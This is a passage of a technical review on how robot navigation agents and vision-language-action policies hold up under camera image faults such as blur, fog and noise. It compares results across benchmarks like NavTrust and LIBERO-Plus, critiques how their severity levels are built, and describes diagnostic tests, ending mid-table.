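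To measure how much bad stopping lowers success, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ended each ObjectNav episode automatically as soon as the object was in range. This raised success by 7.1 points on clean images and 14.0 points under defocus blur, to roughly 38% and 19%. Defocus still halved success, so bad stopping explains only about a quarter of the original 26-point loss. Most of the remaining loss came from episodes in which the agent never reached the object.

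Retraining gives some evidence about whether the degraded images still held enough information. After about 166,000 further training steps with the fault present, PointNav success rose from 33.6% to 91.8% under spatter and from 75.9% to 97.2% under defocus. Most of the original loss therefore seems to come from brittle perception, although the agent retrained in the test apartments and may also have learned their layout. With the narrower view, success reached only 72.9% after retraining, perhaps because that fault removes information the agent needs. Ordinary variations of the training images, such as random crops and colour changes, were less dependable. They raised success with the narrower view to 71.7% but lowered it under spatter to 23.9%.

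### NavTrust and its single severity setting

In *NavTrust* (2026), Jiang and colleagues tested seven newer agents. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav follow written directions from the R2R and RxR datasets. VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL search for objects in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. The benchmark applies four faults to the depth image and eight to the colour image, including lens flare, a black disc in the centre of the view and completely black frames.

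Each image fault has a severity setting from 0 to 1, but the published tests use only the default of 0.5. From that result and the clean one, a reader can't tell whether an agent declined steadily or collapsed just before 0.5, or whether two agents would rank in the opposite order at 0.3. The paper tests more than one level of severity only for language. Hiding 50% of the less important words in the RxR directions lowered success by 12 points for NaVid, 21 for Uni-NaVid and 28 for ETPNav, and hiding 100% left all three wandering almost at random.

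Averaged over the colour faults, VLFM had the highest retention, at 0.94, while on RxR Uni-NaVid retained 0.64 and NaVid 0.62. Black frames produced a similar split. The three agents that use only a colour camera lost 22 points (NaVid), 25 (Uni-NaVid) and 27 (PSL), while ETPNav lost 15 and L3MVN lost none. ETPNav and L3MVN also have a depth camera, which kept working.

### Does a separate depth map protect an agent?

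Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's result to its design. VLFM builds a map from depth readings and uses a separate pretrained vision-language model, BLIP-2, to judge which unexplored area is most likely to contain the target. If the colour image degrades, the map is unaffected.

However, VLFM differs from NaVid and Uni-NaVid in several ways, including its task, its additional sensor and its vision model. Among the agents that search for objects, which all share a task, PSL is the only one without depth, and it still does badly. But PSL also differs from the others in its training and overall design. *NavTrust* offers further explanations, such as, for VLFM, BLIP-2's broad training on real images and, for WMNav, training with varied colours and lighting.

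ROBUSTNAV allows a cleaner comparison because it includes versions of the same agent with and without depth. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested OccAnt, a map-building PointNav agent that comes in both versions. The results below are for level 5 spatter, with the depth image left uncorrupted.

| PointNav success (%) | Clean | Spatter |
|---|---|---|
| No map, colour only | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| No map, colour and depth | 98.5 | 98.9 |
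| Map, colour only | 88.9 | 47.5 |
| Map, colour and depth | 92.5 | 94.8 |

The mapping agent ran in different buildings, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not strictly comparable. Within each half, the depth sensor accounts for nearly all the difference in how much success agents lose. With clean depth, an agent loses nothing even without a map, while an agent with a map loses almost half its success when it has only colour images. The protection that *NavTrust* attributes to VLFM's separate map probably comes mostly from the undamaged depth readings.

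That protection disappears when the depth readings are bad. Random noise in the depth image cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0% and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%. The agent most resistant to colour faults was therefore among the least resistant to this one. WMNav fell only from 55% to 49%, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because it makes its main decisions from the colour image. The same noise lowered ETPNav's success rate on RxR only from 56% to 53%, which fits less well with their description of ETPNav as vulnerable because it chooses its next waypoints from depth alone. Missing depth readings lowered its success rate to 37%.

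ROBUSTNAV reports a similar result. With realistic noise in the depth image, the PointNav agent that uses both sensors succeeded in 85.3% of episodes with clean colour and 77.9% in low light. The colour-only agent succeeded in 94.4% in low light. An agent that has learned to rely on depth can do worse than one that never had depth input, and a test that corrupts only the colour image will not show this.

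### Remedies and a robot trial

Jiang and colleagues tested several remedies on ETPNav, using part of R2R. Under colour faults, training with corrupted images gave a retention of 0.89 to 0.94. Under depth faults, retention was 0.62 without a remedy, 0.67 to 0.75 with this kind of training, 0.85 when the agent learned from an already hardened copy of itself, and 0.89 with small correction layers added to the depth network. When the same kind of layer was added to the colour network, retention was only 0.33. The training used the benchmark's own types of fault, so these results are weak evidence of how well the remedies would work on new types.

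Average retention can also rise while success under one type of fault falls sharply. Keeping one fault throughout each training episode, instead of changing it every frame, raised average depth retention from 0.67 to 0.72. Success under depth noise rose from 33% to 59%, but success with missing depth readings fell from 51% to 25%. Keeping one fault per episode would therefore be the worse choice for a robot that works around glass, where depth readings are often missing.

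The team also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean images, each reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed both in noisy low light and with black frames, while ETPNav took 50 steps in noisy low light and 52 with black frames. After training with corrupted images, ETPNav took 42 and 46 steps. These differences are in the same direction as in the simulations, but there is only one step count or one failure per condition, so a repeat could easily change the smaller ones.

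### Fog, snow and the training data

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *FlowDec*, tested NaVid and Uni-NaVid under 12 colour faults, with 1,839 episodes per condition on R2R and 3,669 on RxR. They report that fog and snow do severe harm, while blur and changes in brightness do little. They attribute the difference to the training data, which contain plenty of lighting variation and motion blur but little bad weather or sensor noise.

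| Success on R2R (%) | NaVid | Uni-NaVid |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| Fog | 17.3 | 31.1 |
| Snow | 21.3 | 30.7 |
| Low contrast | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4 | 31.9 |
| Motion blur | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| Darkness | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Increased brightness | 34.5 | 36.9 |

The explanation fits only part of the table. Motion blur is supposed to be familiar, yet it removes over a third of NaVid's successes. Low contrast, which indoor lighting can easily produce, hurts NaVid as much as snow does. For Uni-NaVid, defocus blur is as harmful as fog. Zhang and Chen didn't count how often each condition occurs in the training data. They also didn't test the explanation directly by retraining an agent with one condition added or removed.

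The severity levels are also not reported, so the fog may have been stronger than the blur, especially since ImageNet-C's fog is strong even at its mildest level. Because the routes are indoors, the fog and snow tests measure how the agents respond to unfamiliar images more than how they would handle conditions they would actually meet.

The choice of faults also affects comparisons between agents. Averaged over the 12 faults on RxR, NaVid retains about 77% of its clean success and Uni-NaVid 66%. In *NavTrust*, the two agents were almost level on the same dataset, with Uni-NaVid slightly ahead. Neither is now among the strongest agents on clean images; *What Limits Vision and Language Navigation* (2026) reports 81.1% on R2R for the StereoNav agent. It is an open question whether the newer agents also retain more of their clean success under these faults.

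*FlowDec* is a program that repairs each image before the agent receives it. Over the six most harmful faults on R2R, it raised NaVid's average success from 21.6% to about 27%, recovering roughly a quarter of the loss. It added 173 milliseconds to the 370 that NaVid takes per step. Zhang and Chen also tested it on a four-legged robot, running 20 trials of each of four tasks, two indoors with artificial noise and two outdoors with real changes of light and motion blur. NaVid succeeded in 14 of the 80 trials without the repair and 25 with it. Every task improved, but by only one to four successes, which is too few to establish a benefit for any single task. They ran no trials under good conditions, so we can't tell how many of the 55 remaining failures were due to the images.

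## Results for robot arms

Most published tests of VLAs under image faults use LIBERO, which has 40 simulated tasks in four sets of ten. LIBERO-Spatial is the bowl-and-plate set that Fu and colleagues used. In LIBERO-Object, the arm puts a named grocery, such as butter or ketchup, into a basket. In LIBERO-Goal, the arm performs different actions with the same few objects, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each task in LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, combines several steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

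On clean images, these tasks no longer separate the better policies. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven policies with success rates between 96.7% and 97.5%. With 2,000 episodes per policy, the 95% interval for a difference between two of them is about ±1.1 points, which is larger than the 0.8-point gap between the first and the seventh.

A policy can also do well on LIBERO without following its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the original one. Told to fetch butter in a scene where the training task had been to fetch alphabet soup, the arm fetched the soup. High clean scores therefore partly reflect the test scenes' close resemblance to the training data.

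### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* changes those scenes in seven ways:

| Kind of change | What differs from the original task | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (up to double), position (15–75°) or direction (2–10°) | 1,599 |
| Robot | Starting joint angles | 1,550 |
| Language | Wording of the instruction | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Texture of the walls, floor or tabletop | 1,076 |
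| Sensor noise | Blur or fog in the scene camera's image | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new position | 1,525 |

The team generated 14,000 candidate tasks, ran several policies on them, and removed those that all or most of the policies solved. The remaining 10,030 are therefore harder than a random sample of the candidates.

Despite its name, the sensor-noise category contains no random pixel noise. It has four kinds of blur, plus fog. The published parameter table gives settings for the weakest and strongest of five levels:

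| Fault | Parameters | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Radius; spread | 5; 2 | 35; 20 |
| Gaussian blur | Spread | 1 | 10 |
| Zoom blur | Upper limit of enlargement | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| Fog | Density; decay rate | 0.5; 3.0 | 5.0; 1.3 |
| Glass blur | Smoothing; pixel shift; repeats | 0.5; 1; 3 | 2.5; 5; 1 |

Anyone using these levels should measure their strength first. Glass blur uses more smoothing and larger pixel shifts at level 5 but fewer repeats, and Saxena and colleagues found that a similar filter could do less harm at a higher setting. One sample image of zoom blur is also labelled "severity 9", although the table stops at 5.

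The instructions need checking too. Yin and colleagues report that, for every kind of change except language, the official instruction ends with a leftover tag such as "table 1". They passed the tag to their policy, so a tester who removes it is running a slightly different test.

The original study covered ten policies, including three versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Most date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

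| Success (%) | Clean | All changes | Noise | Light | Background | Camera | Layout | Robot | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 41.6 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 39.0 | 12.8 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 2.2 | 62.1 | 37.0 | 65.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 21.2 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 46.2 | 69.6 |
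| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 13.8 | 68.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 61.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 88.3 | 91.6 | 55.2 | 74.2 | 31.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 75.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 56.4 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 79.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four sets | 97.6 | 67.9 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 55.6 | 68.7 | 21.7 | 81.0 |
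| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 10.4 | 69.9 | 38.6 | 70.5 |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are two points apart on clean images and 27 points apart here. A new camera position or starting pose harms most of the policies more than blur and fog do.

The noise scores partly reflect how many cameras a policy has. Because the benchmark corrupts only the scene camera, a policy with a wrist camera keeps one clean view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 75.8% under noise with a wrist camera and 49.9% without one. In a separate test, *LIBERO-Plus* replaced the scene camera's image with a black frame, and three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of episodes. A noise score of 75% is therefore weak evidence that a two-camera policy can interpret blurred images.

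Combining changes lowered success rates more than expected from their separate effects. In 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.5% with noise alone and 85.8% with a new background alone. With both, it succeeded in 51.1%, compared with the roughly 63% expected if each change had removed the same share of successes as it did alone.

The team also trained the all-sets version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with similar changes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5% and its noise score from 78.6% to 89.3%. The training used the same types of fault as the test, at different settings, so the gain does not show whether such training would help with new types of fault.

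### Difficulty levels based on model results

*LIBERO-Plus* also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels, which are separate from the blur and fog settings. To assign the levels, the team ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA on every task. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four models solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on to level 5, which contains those that none solved.

For those four policies, average success must fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% across the levels, whatever the images look like. Even if every result were a coin toss, sorting the tasks by number of heads would produce the same straight line. The preprint nevertheless plots success against these levels and describes them as increasing "intensity". A level 5 task may have much lighter fog than a level 1 task but a more awkward grasp.

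A severity scale has to be set without using the results it will later explain. These levels don't meet that condition for the four reference policies, and they don't measure severity for any other policy either. If a fifth policy's success falls steeply from level 1 to level 5, it tends to fail on the same tasks as those four. Yin and colleagues report that SimpleMemVLA's success fell from 90.5% at level 1 to 88.1%, 83.4%, 74.3% and 56.3% at levels 2 to 5. They reasonably conclude that easy tasks alone don't account for its overall score, but the figures don't show how the policy responds as a disturbance gets stronger.

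The levels also bias comparisons between policies. SimpleMemVLA is bound to beat OpenVLA-OFT at level 5, because the team assigned a task to that level only if OpenVLA-OFT and the other three policies had failed it.

### Five faults in one noise score

SimpleMemVLA is a VLA that keeps recent video as memory, up to 30 seconds of it in the LIBERO tests. Trained only on standard LIBERO, it scored 78.4% overall on LIBERO-Plus and 74.2% under sensor noise. Yin and colleagues usefully split the noise score by fault and severity:

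| Success (%) | Low | Middle | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 100 | 95 | 76 | 87.8 |
| Glass blur | 93 | 89 | 79 | 85.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 95 | 78 | 47 | 69.2 |
| Zoom blur | 96 | 77 | 44 | 62.5 |
| Fog | 93 | 80 | 39 | 60.7 |

Averaging the five faults equally gives about 95% at low severity, 84% at middle and 57% at high. The low-severity average is only slightly below the clean score of 97.5%. For every fault, the "All" figure is below the simple average of the three severities, so the benchmark must contain more tasks at the severe end. A different mix of severities would have changed the 74.2% figure even with the same policy.

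If the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the 15 cells, each cell has about 100 tasks, and a score near 45% is uncertain by about ten points either way. The ranking of zoom blur, fog and Gaussian blur at high severity is therefore unreliable. The gap between these three and motion and glass blur is too large to be due to chance.

Yin and colleagues attribute that gap to whether the fault preserves the scene's layout. Motion and glass blur smear textures and edges but leave objects roughly where they were. Zoom blur overlays enlarged copies of the image, which shifts the objects' apparent positions. Fog adds a random pattern of brightness that changes with every frame, so the frames in the policy's memory no longer match. Strong Gaussian blur erases object boundaries.

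They tested none of these explanations. The one for fog would be easy to check by keeping the same fog pattern for the whole episode. If the changing pattern causes the drop in performance, this should restore much of what was lost. The faults' settings also aren't matched for strength, so the fog may simply be stronger than the motion blur.

Lee and colleagues tested the same five faults and found evidence against layout as a general explanation. GR00T N1.7 coped far better with fog than with glass blur, while SimpleMemVLA coped better with glass blur. The explanation may still hold for SimpleMemVLA, whose long memory could make it unusually sensitive to flickering fog.

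Yin and colleagues also say that the steady decline with severity rules out a threshold effect, but three broad severity groups can't establish that. If the policy failed abruptly at some setting within the high group, the group's average would still look like part of a gradual decline.

### How much newer policies have improved

A higher total on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean better tolerance of degraded images. SimpleMemVLA's overall score is almost nine points above OpenVLA-OFT's, but its noise score is slightly lower (74.2% against 75.8%). Most of the improvement comes from camera position (76.9%) and the arm's starting pose (68.4%). MemoryVLA++, another recent policy with a memory, scored 73.1% overall and 63.5% under noise.

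Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *HOG-WAM*, targeted visual faults directly. They started from FastWAM, a policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions, and also trained it to predict the edges in future images. The overall score rose from 74.5% to 75.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Under sensor noise, the score rose from 74.1% to 78.9%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.9 to 8.7 points. Sensor noise was the only one of the seven kinds of change to show a clear difference, and the intervals aren't adjusted for the seven comparisons. The 78.9% also only matches the score of π0, one of the policies in the original study.

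Policies with the same name can score very differently. Yin and colleagues quote 51.5% overall and 37.7% under noise for FastWAM, while the version that Dong and colleagues trained scored 74.5% overall and 74.1% under noise. The gap between the two versions is far larger than the gain from edge prediction. A fair test of a new method therefore needs a baseline with matched training, which Dong and colleagues provided.

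Two policies, FastWAM and HOG-WAM, were also tested on a real Franka arm with synthetic noise added to its camera images. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, plus a component proportional to brightness. Over four tasks, with 25 trials per task in each condition, FastWAM's success rate fell from 40% to 17% and HOG-WAM's from 59% to 24%. HOG-WAM did better in both conditions, but the two kept almost the same share of their clean performance (about 43% for FastWAM and 41% for HOG-WAM). On the real arm, HOG-WAM's extra training therefore seems to have improved general skill more than resistance to noise. In the RoboTwin simulator, where both policies succeeded about 92% of the time without noise, the same noise lowered success by only 13 points for FastWAM and 9 for HOG-WAM.

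The highest score on the *LIBERO-Plus* project page is 82.1%, for a policy called SRPO. That score is an average with no breakdown by fault, so it doesn't show whether SRPO copes better with blur or fog.

### LIBERO-MOR and the idea of a hard corruption

LIBERO-MOR, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes 22 disturbances, ten of which are visual faults. The other 12 affect the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its actions, or the physical scene. Its episodes cover all 40 LIBERO tasks.

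| Success (%) | Clean | All 22 disturbances | Visual faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 56.2 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 57.1 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 31.2 |

CogACT scores one point below AVA-VLA on clean images but almost nine points above it under disturbance. Visual faults account for about a third of that gap. Much of the rest comes from AVA-VLA's weakness when its instruction contains irrelevant clauses or its position readings are wrong or missing. Similarly, π0.5 has the best overall score but comes fourth on visual faults. For choosing a policy for a robot with a dirty camera, the last column is a better guide than the overall score, and the results for the particular fault are better still.

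Under motion blur, retention averaged over filters 5, 9 and 15 pixels wide ranged from 2.3% for UniVLA to 68.6% for TBD-VLA. UniVLA's success rate had already fallen to 4.0% at the mildest setting. The average retention across all seven policies was 45.9%, which is a poor summary of either UniVLA or TBD-VLA.

Whether motion blur is a "hard" corruption therefore depends on the policy as well as the settings. The order of difficulty can even reverse between policies. UniVLA retained ten times as much performance when a mask covered part of the image as it did under motion blur, while TBD-VLA retained much less with the mask than with the blur. There is a better case for calling the mask hard, because it covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image and no policy retained more than 44.2% of its performance on average. The mask may often have hidden something that any policy would need.

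LIBERO-MOR's retention figures are problematic, however, because disturbances that ought to be almost harmless greatly reduced success. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the brightness range lowered every policy's success rate by 25 to 35 points. For π0.5, noise of just 1% lowered success from 97.0% to 74.0%, and raising the noise to 5% lowered it by only another four points. Yet in Fu and colleagues' bowl-and-plate tests, π0.5's success rate did not fall under much stronger noise.

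The time limit, as well as the image fault, may have contributed to these losses. Chen and colleagues stop every episode after 220 steps, while the official LIBERO-Plus limits are 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps, depending on the task set. A small delay could therefore turn a slow success into a failure. But the clean episodes supposedly had the same limit, and π0.5 still succeeded in 93.0% of episodes with five extra objects in the scene, so the time limit can't be the whole explanation.

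Until someone finds the cause, it is safer to compare each severity level with the mildest one than with the clean score. On that comparison, π0.5's success rate under motion blur still drops sharply, from 65.0% to 0.5%. TBD-VLA looks better than it did against the clean score, because its success rate stayed at about 65% at all three levels of motion blur. That is close to its 66.5% under the 3% noise, so blur may have caused little of the one-third drop from the clean score seen at the mildest level.

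### Vision compared with other weak points

A camera sweep covers only one of the ways a robot arm can fail. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested 17 disturbances on OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0: six to the camera images, five to the actions, three to the surroundings and three to the instruction. It concluded that actions, which are the policy's output, were the most fragile. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the maximum reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. Image faults did serious harm only at high levels.

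Chen and colleagues found a different order. On average, their seven policies retained 60.8% of clean performance under action faults and 55.4% under visual ones. The mask over part of the image did the most harm of all 22 disturbances, followed by errors in the reported position of the gripper. Action noise did fairly little harm in their tests. π0.5 still succeeded in 68.5% of episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same number at which π0 failed completely in the other study. The two studies tested different policies and may have used different types of noise. A constant error, for example, pushes the arm further off course at every step, while random errors partly cancel out.

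The two rankings also depend on how each team set its levels. Guo and colleagues express every disturbance as a percentage of the largest possible value, but most people would barely notice a 2.5% change in pixel brightness, while a 2.5% error in an arm movement can make the robot miss a handle. Neither study can therefore show that vision or action is the weaker part in general. An engineer would need to know how large each error is on the actual robot.

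Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that resistance to image faults doesn't automatically carry over to other disturbances. They added BYOVLA, a method that finds and paints over distracting parts of the image, to π0. This raised success by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 with Gaussian noise, but by only 4.0 on average over all the visual faults. It made no measurable difference against disturbances outside the image.

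## Finding out why performance fell

A single policy can produce every curve shape a tester is likely to see. Fu and colleagues tested one policy on the grocery tasks of LIBERO-Object, and it succeeded in 96.0% of episodes with clean images.

| Success (%) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.6 | 93.0 | 83.0 | Gradual decline |
| Gaussian blur | 93.0 | 82.2 | 20.2 | Sudden drop |
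| Fog | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | Flat line |
| Zoom blur | 48.0 | 5.8 | 18.0 | Reversal |

Each shape has several possible causes that need different fixes. Training on foggy images may help a policy that fails because it was trained on little fog, but it won't help if the robot's camera can no longer pick up the target. To tell the causes apart, the tester has to change something other than the severity and rerun the episodes.

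### A gradual decline

Success may fall steadily because the fault removed information the task needs. Alternatively, the information may still be in the image, but in a form the policy never learned to read, which is brittle perception. Or the policy may perceive the scene well enough while control fails, for example because a slow image filter delays each command or because hesitant movements use up the time limit.

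Having a person steer the robot by remote control, seeing only the corrupted images, can help show whether the policy failed because the images lacked the information it needed or because they looked unfamiliar. If the person succeeds where the policy fails, the information was there. If both fail, the information may be missing, but this is weaker evidence because Shen and colleagues found that networks can beat people on very noisy images. Remote control is hard even with clean images, so the person should also do runs with those for comparison. Each run should start from a new position, or the person will work partly from memory.

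To separate perception failures from control failures, the tester can supply the objects' true positions, which a simulator always has. Success should recover if perception was at fault and stay low if control was. Most VLAs have no input for coordinates, so this test usually requires a second controller, trained to use positions and run with the same arm, delays and time limit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a partial version by ending navigation episodes automatically at the goal, so the agent didn't have to judge whether it had arrived.

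A less demanding check is to pause the simulation, give the policy a clean and a corrupted image of the same moment, and compare the movements it plans from each. Lee and colleagues did this at 1,000 moments when a fault had just begun. The typical distance between the two plans was 1.29, on a scale that combines 42 steps of the plan. The plan made just before the fault, though slightly out of date, was only 0.64 from the plan based on the clean image. The corruption therefore changed the policy's actions immediately, before any errors could accumulate.

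If the two plans had nearly matched and the episodes had still failed, control would be the more likely cause. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a failure of that kind, although the missing input was the arm's joint readings, not vision. A policy without those readings predicted the movements in recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, but it failed when it had to control the arm itself.

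### Restoring the image and rerunning

Another way to test for brittle perception is to repair the image without changing the policy. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* does this with the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), a separate network between the camera and the policy that estimates the clean image from the corrupted one. CRT was trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel, preserve local structure, and produce output that a second network couldn't distinguish from a real clean image.

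| Success on LIBERO-10 (%) | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

The striking result is π0.5 under the dense black lines, where success fell from 90% to 2% and returned to 87% with CRT. The policy was the same in both runs, and CRT had no access to the clean image. Let s be the positions of the objects in one episode, x′ the corrupted image and G(x′) the restored one. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

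I(s; G(x′)) ≤ I(s; x′),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A restorer can't create information about where this particular mug is standing. It can only rearrange what the corrupted image still contains, or fill gaps with what it learned in training.

That second possibility limits what we can infer. The researchers trained CRT on one successful run of each of the ten tasks they later used for testing, with the same types of corruption. LIBERO's scenes vary little between episodes, so CRT could have learned where a mug usually stands and filled one in there. The black lines leave half of the image visible in strips spread over the whole scene, so CRT would seldom need to do this, and brittle perception is the best explanation for the collapse under that corruption.

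The black square result is harder to explain, because CRT raised success from 65% to 89% even though nothing behind the square is visible in that image. Perhaps π0.5 didn't need the hidden region and the unfamiliar black shape disrupted its behavior, or perhaps CRT filled in the missing objects based on its training images. Moving the objects to places that appear in none of those images would help to distinguish the two explanations. If CRT is relying on its training images, it would paint the mug in its old place, and the arm would reach for it there.

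A restorer with no training avoids this problem because it has no remembered scenes to draw on. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang and colleagues used a simple program that filled black patches from the surrounding pixels and smoothed away noise. They tested it with X-VLA in 300 episodes where noise and black patches appeared mid-task. The program raised success by 7.0 points, to about 48%, which was still 19.3 points below the runs without the fault. The 7-point gain is a low estimate of how much usable information the policy was missing, since a better program might recover more. It isn't directly comparable with the gain in the CRT tests, which used different policies and faults.

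A failed restoration is much weaker evidence about why performance fell than a successful one. CRT lowered SmolVLA's success on clean images from 43% to 33%, so it introduces a disturbance of its own. It also made both policies worse under Gaussian noise, although the paper lists π0.5's change from 87% to 79% as a recovery. A policy may also need to adapt to restored images before it can use them. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) separates restoration from adaptation in a VLM answering questions about photographs. Under the strongest blur, restoring the model's internal representation of the image lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 54.6%. Restoring it and also adapting the part of the model that processes it gave 56.5%. These differences are small, but they are consistent with a need for adaptation.

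### Where the episodes break

How far a failed episode got helps to separate a policy that can't find its target from one that lacks precision. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GR00T N1.5 on four long household tasks, such as washing lettuce, from 20 starting states each. The simulator checked off milestones in order, such as an object reaching its container. The last row of this table covers only episodes that succeeded on clean images and failed with blur.

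| Gaussian blur, spread in pixels | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 73.8 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| New failures before the first milestone | – | 8 of 22 | 26 of 44 | 59 of 59 |

With mild blur, most of the new failures came after the arm had reached at least one milestone, which fits a loss of precision or small errors adding up. With the strongest blur, no episode in this group reached even the first milestone, which fits a policy that can't find its target.

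Wang and colleagues point out that the first missed milestone isn't necessarily where the trouble began. An arm may grip a bowl badly and drop it much later. They also compare mild blur with a moderate change of camera angle, each of which lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. Under blur, 8 of the 22 new failures (36%) came before the first milestone, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) under the camera change. These numbers are too small to establish a difference.

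Zhang and colleagues have larger numbers for X-VLA with a displaced camera. The gripper never came within 18 cm of the relevant object in 119 of 640 failures (19%) at a quarter of the full camera shift, 305 of 930 (33%) at half the shift, and 516 of 987 (52%) at the full shift. So after a small shift, the policy usually still went to roughly the right place and failed there.

A handover test can show more precisely when an episode went wrong. *Let It Be Simple* took snapshots of successful and failed runs at matching moments and let two policies continue from each. A tester can adapt this to one policy by saving the simulator's state partway through a blurred episode, then continuing it once with blur and once with clean images. If the episode succeeds only with clean images, the arm was still in a recoverable position at the snapshot. If it fails both times, an earlier mistake had probably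 already put the scene beyond recovery, and the tester can try an earlier snapshot.

### A sudden drop

Anything that causes a gradual decline can also cause a sudden drop. Two other possible causes are a large step in the severity scale and errors that accumulate over many decisions, which can turn a small loss of accuracy into a collapse in performance.

The tester first checks whether the severity scale caused the drop, by adding intermediate levels and plotting success against a physical quantity, such as blur width in pixels. If it did, the curve will now slope gently. If the drop remains sharp, the tester compares the actions chosen from clean and corrupted images of the same moments, at severities above and below the drop. The actions should change abruptly at the drop if perception breaks down there, whereas accumulating errors should make success collapse even though the actions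 change smoothly with severity.

A robot's actions can change abruptly whether or not the information it needs has disappeared from the images. If blur has become wider than the handle the arm must grasp, for example, people working from the same images should start to fail at about the same severity. In the CRT results, π0.5's success fell from 62% to 2% as coverage by black lines rose from 20% to 50%, but with restored images it was 89% and 87% at those levels. The amount of picture that remained therefore probably didn't cause the drop.

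### A flat line

A curve may stay high because the policy has good vision or because it barely uses its camera. Before choosing between these explanations, the tester should check that the fault is strong enough to matter and that no second camera still provides a clean view. A flat line near the bottom means little, since the success rate of a policy that almost always fails can't fall much further. In one group of *LIBERO-MAX* episodes with rearranged objects, SmolVLA succeeded only 0.4% of the time before any mid-task change.

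*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) shows how little vision a familiar task can require. Its small policy predicts its sensor readings and uses the real camera images and joint readings only to correct those predictions. With the corrections switched off, the policy had no sensory input but still succeeded in 77.3% of episodes on the three shorter LIBERO sets, compared with 86.1% with them on. A fault that only hid the scene would probably lower this policy's success rate by no more than about nine percentage points, so a nearly flat curve would not be evidence of good vision.

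Most policies have no such switch, but the tester can replace their images with black or uniform frames. A policy that keeps succeeding doesn't need the camera for that task. *LIBERO-Plus* applied the same logic to language by blanking the instruction. A collapse is harder to interpret because the replacement frame is itself unfamiliar. *DeRail* (2026) gave several large policies one constant average image throughout LIBERO episodes. Their movements became erratic or repetitive, and success fell to nearly zero, even though the objects hardly change position. The policies clearly respond to images, but the collapse doesn't show that they use them to locate anything.

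Frames from another episode are a better control, because they look normal but contain the wrong information. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) used such frames to test a policy trained on short movements, such as raising or lowering the gripper. The researchers changed the image but kept the instruction and joint readings fixed, and ran 100 cases of each kind. By chance, half the movements would go in the instructed direction.

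| Image given to the policy | Movements in the instructed direction (%) |
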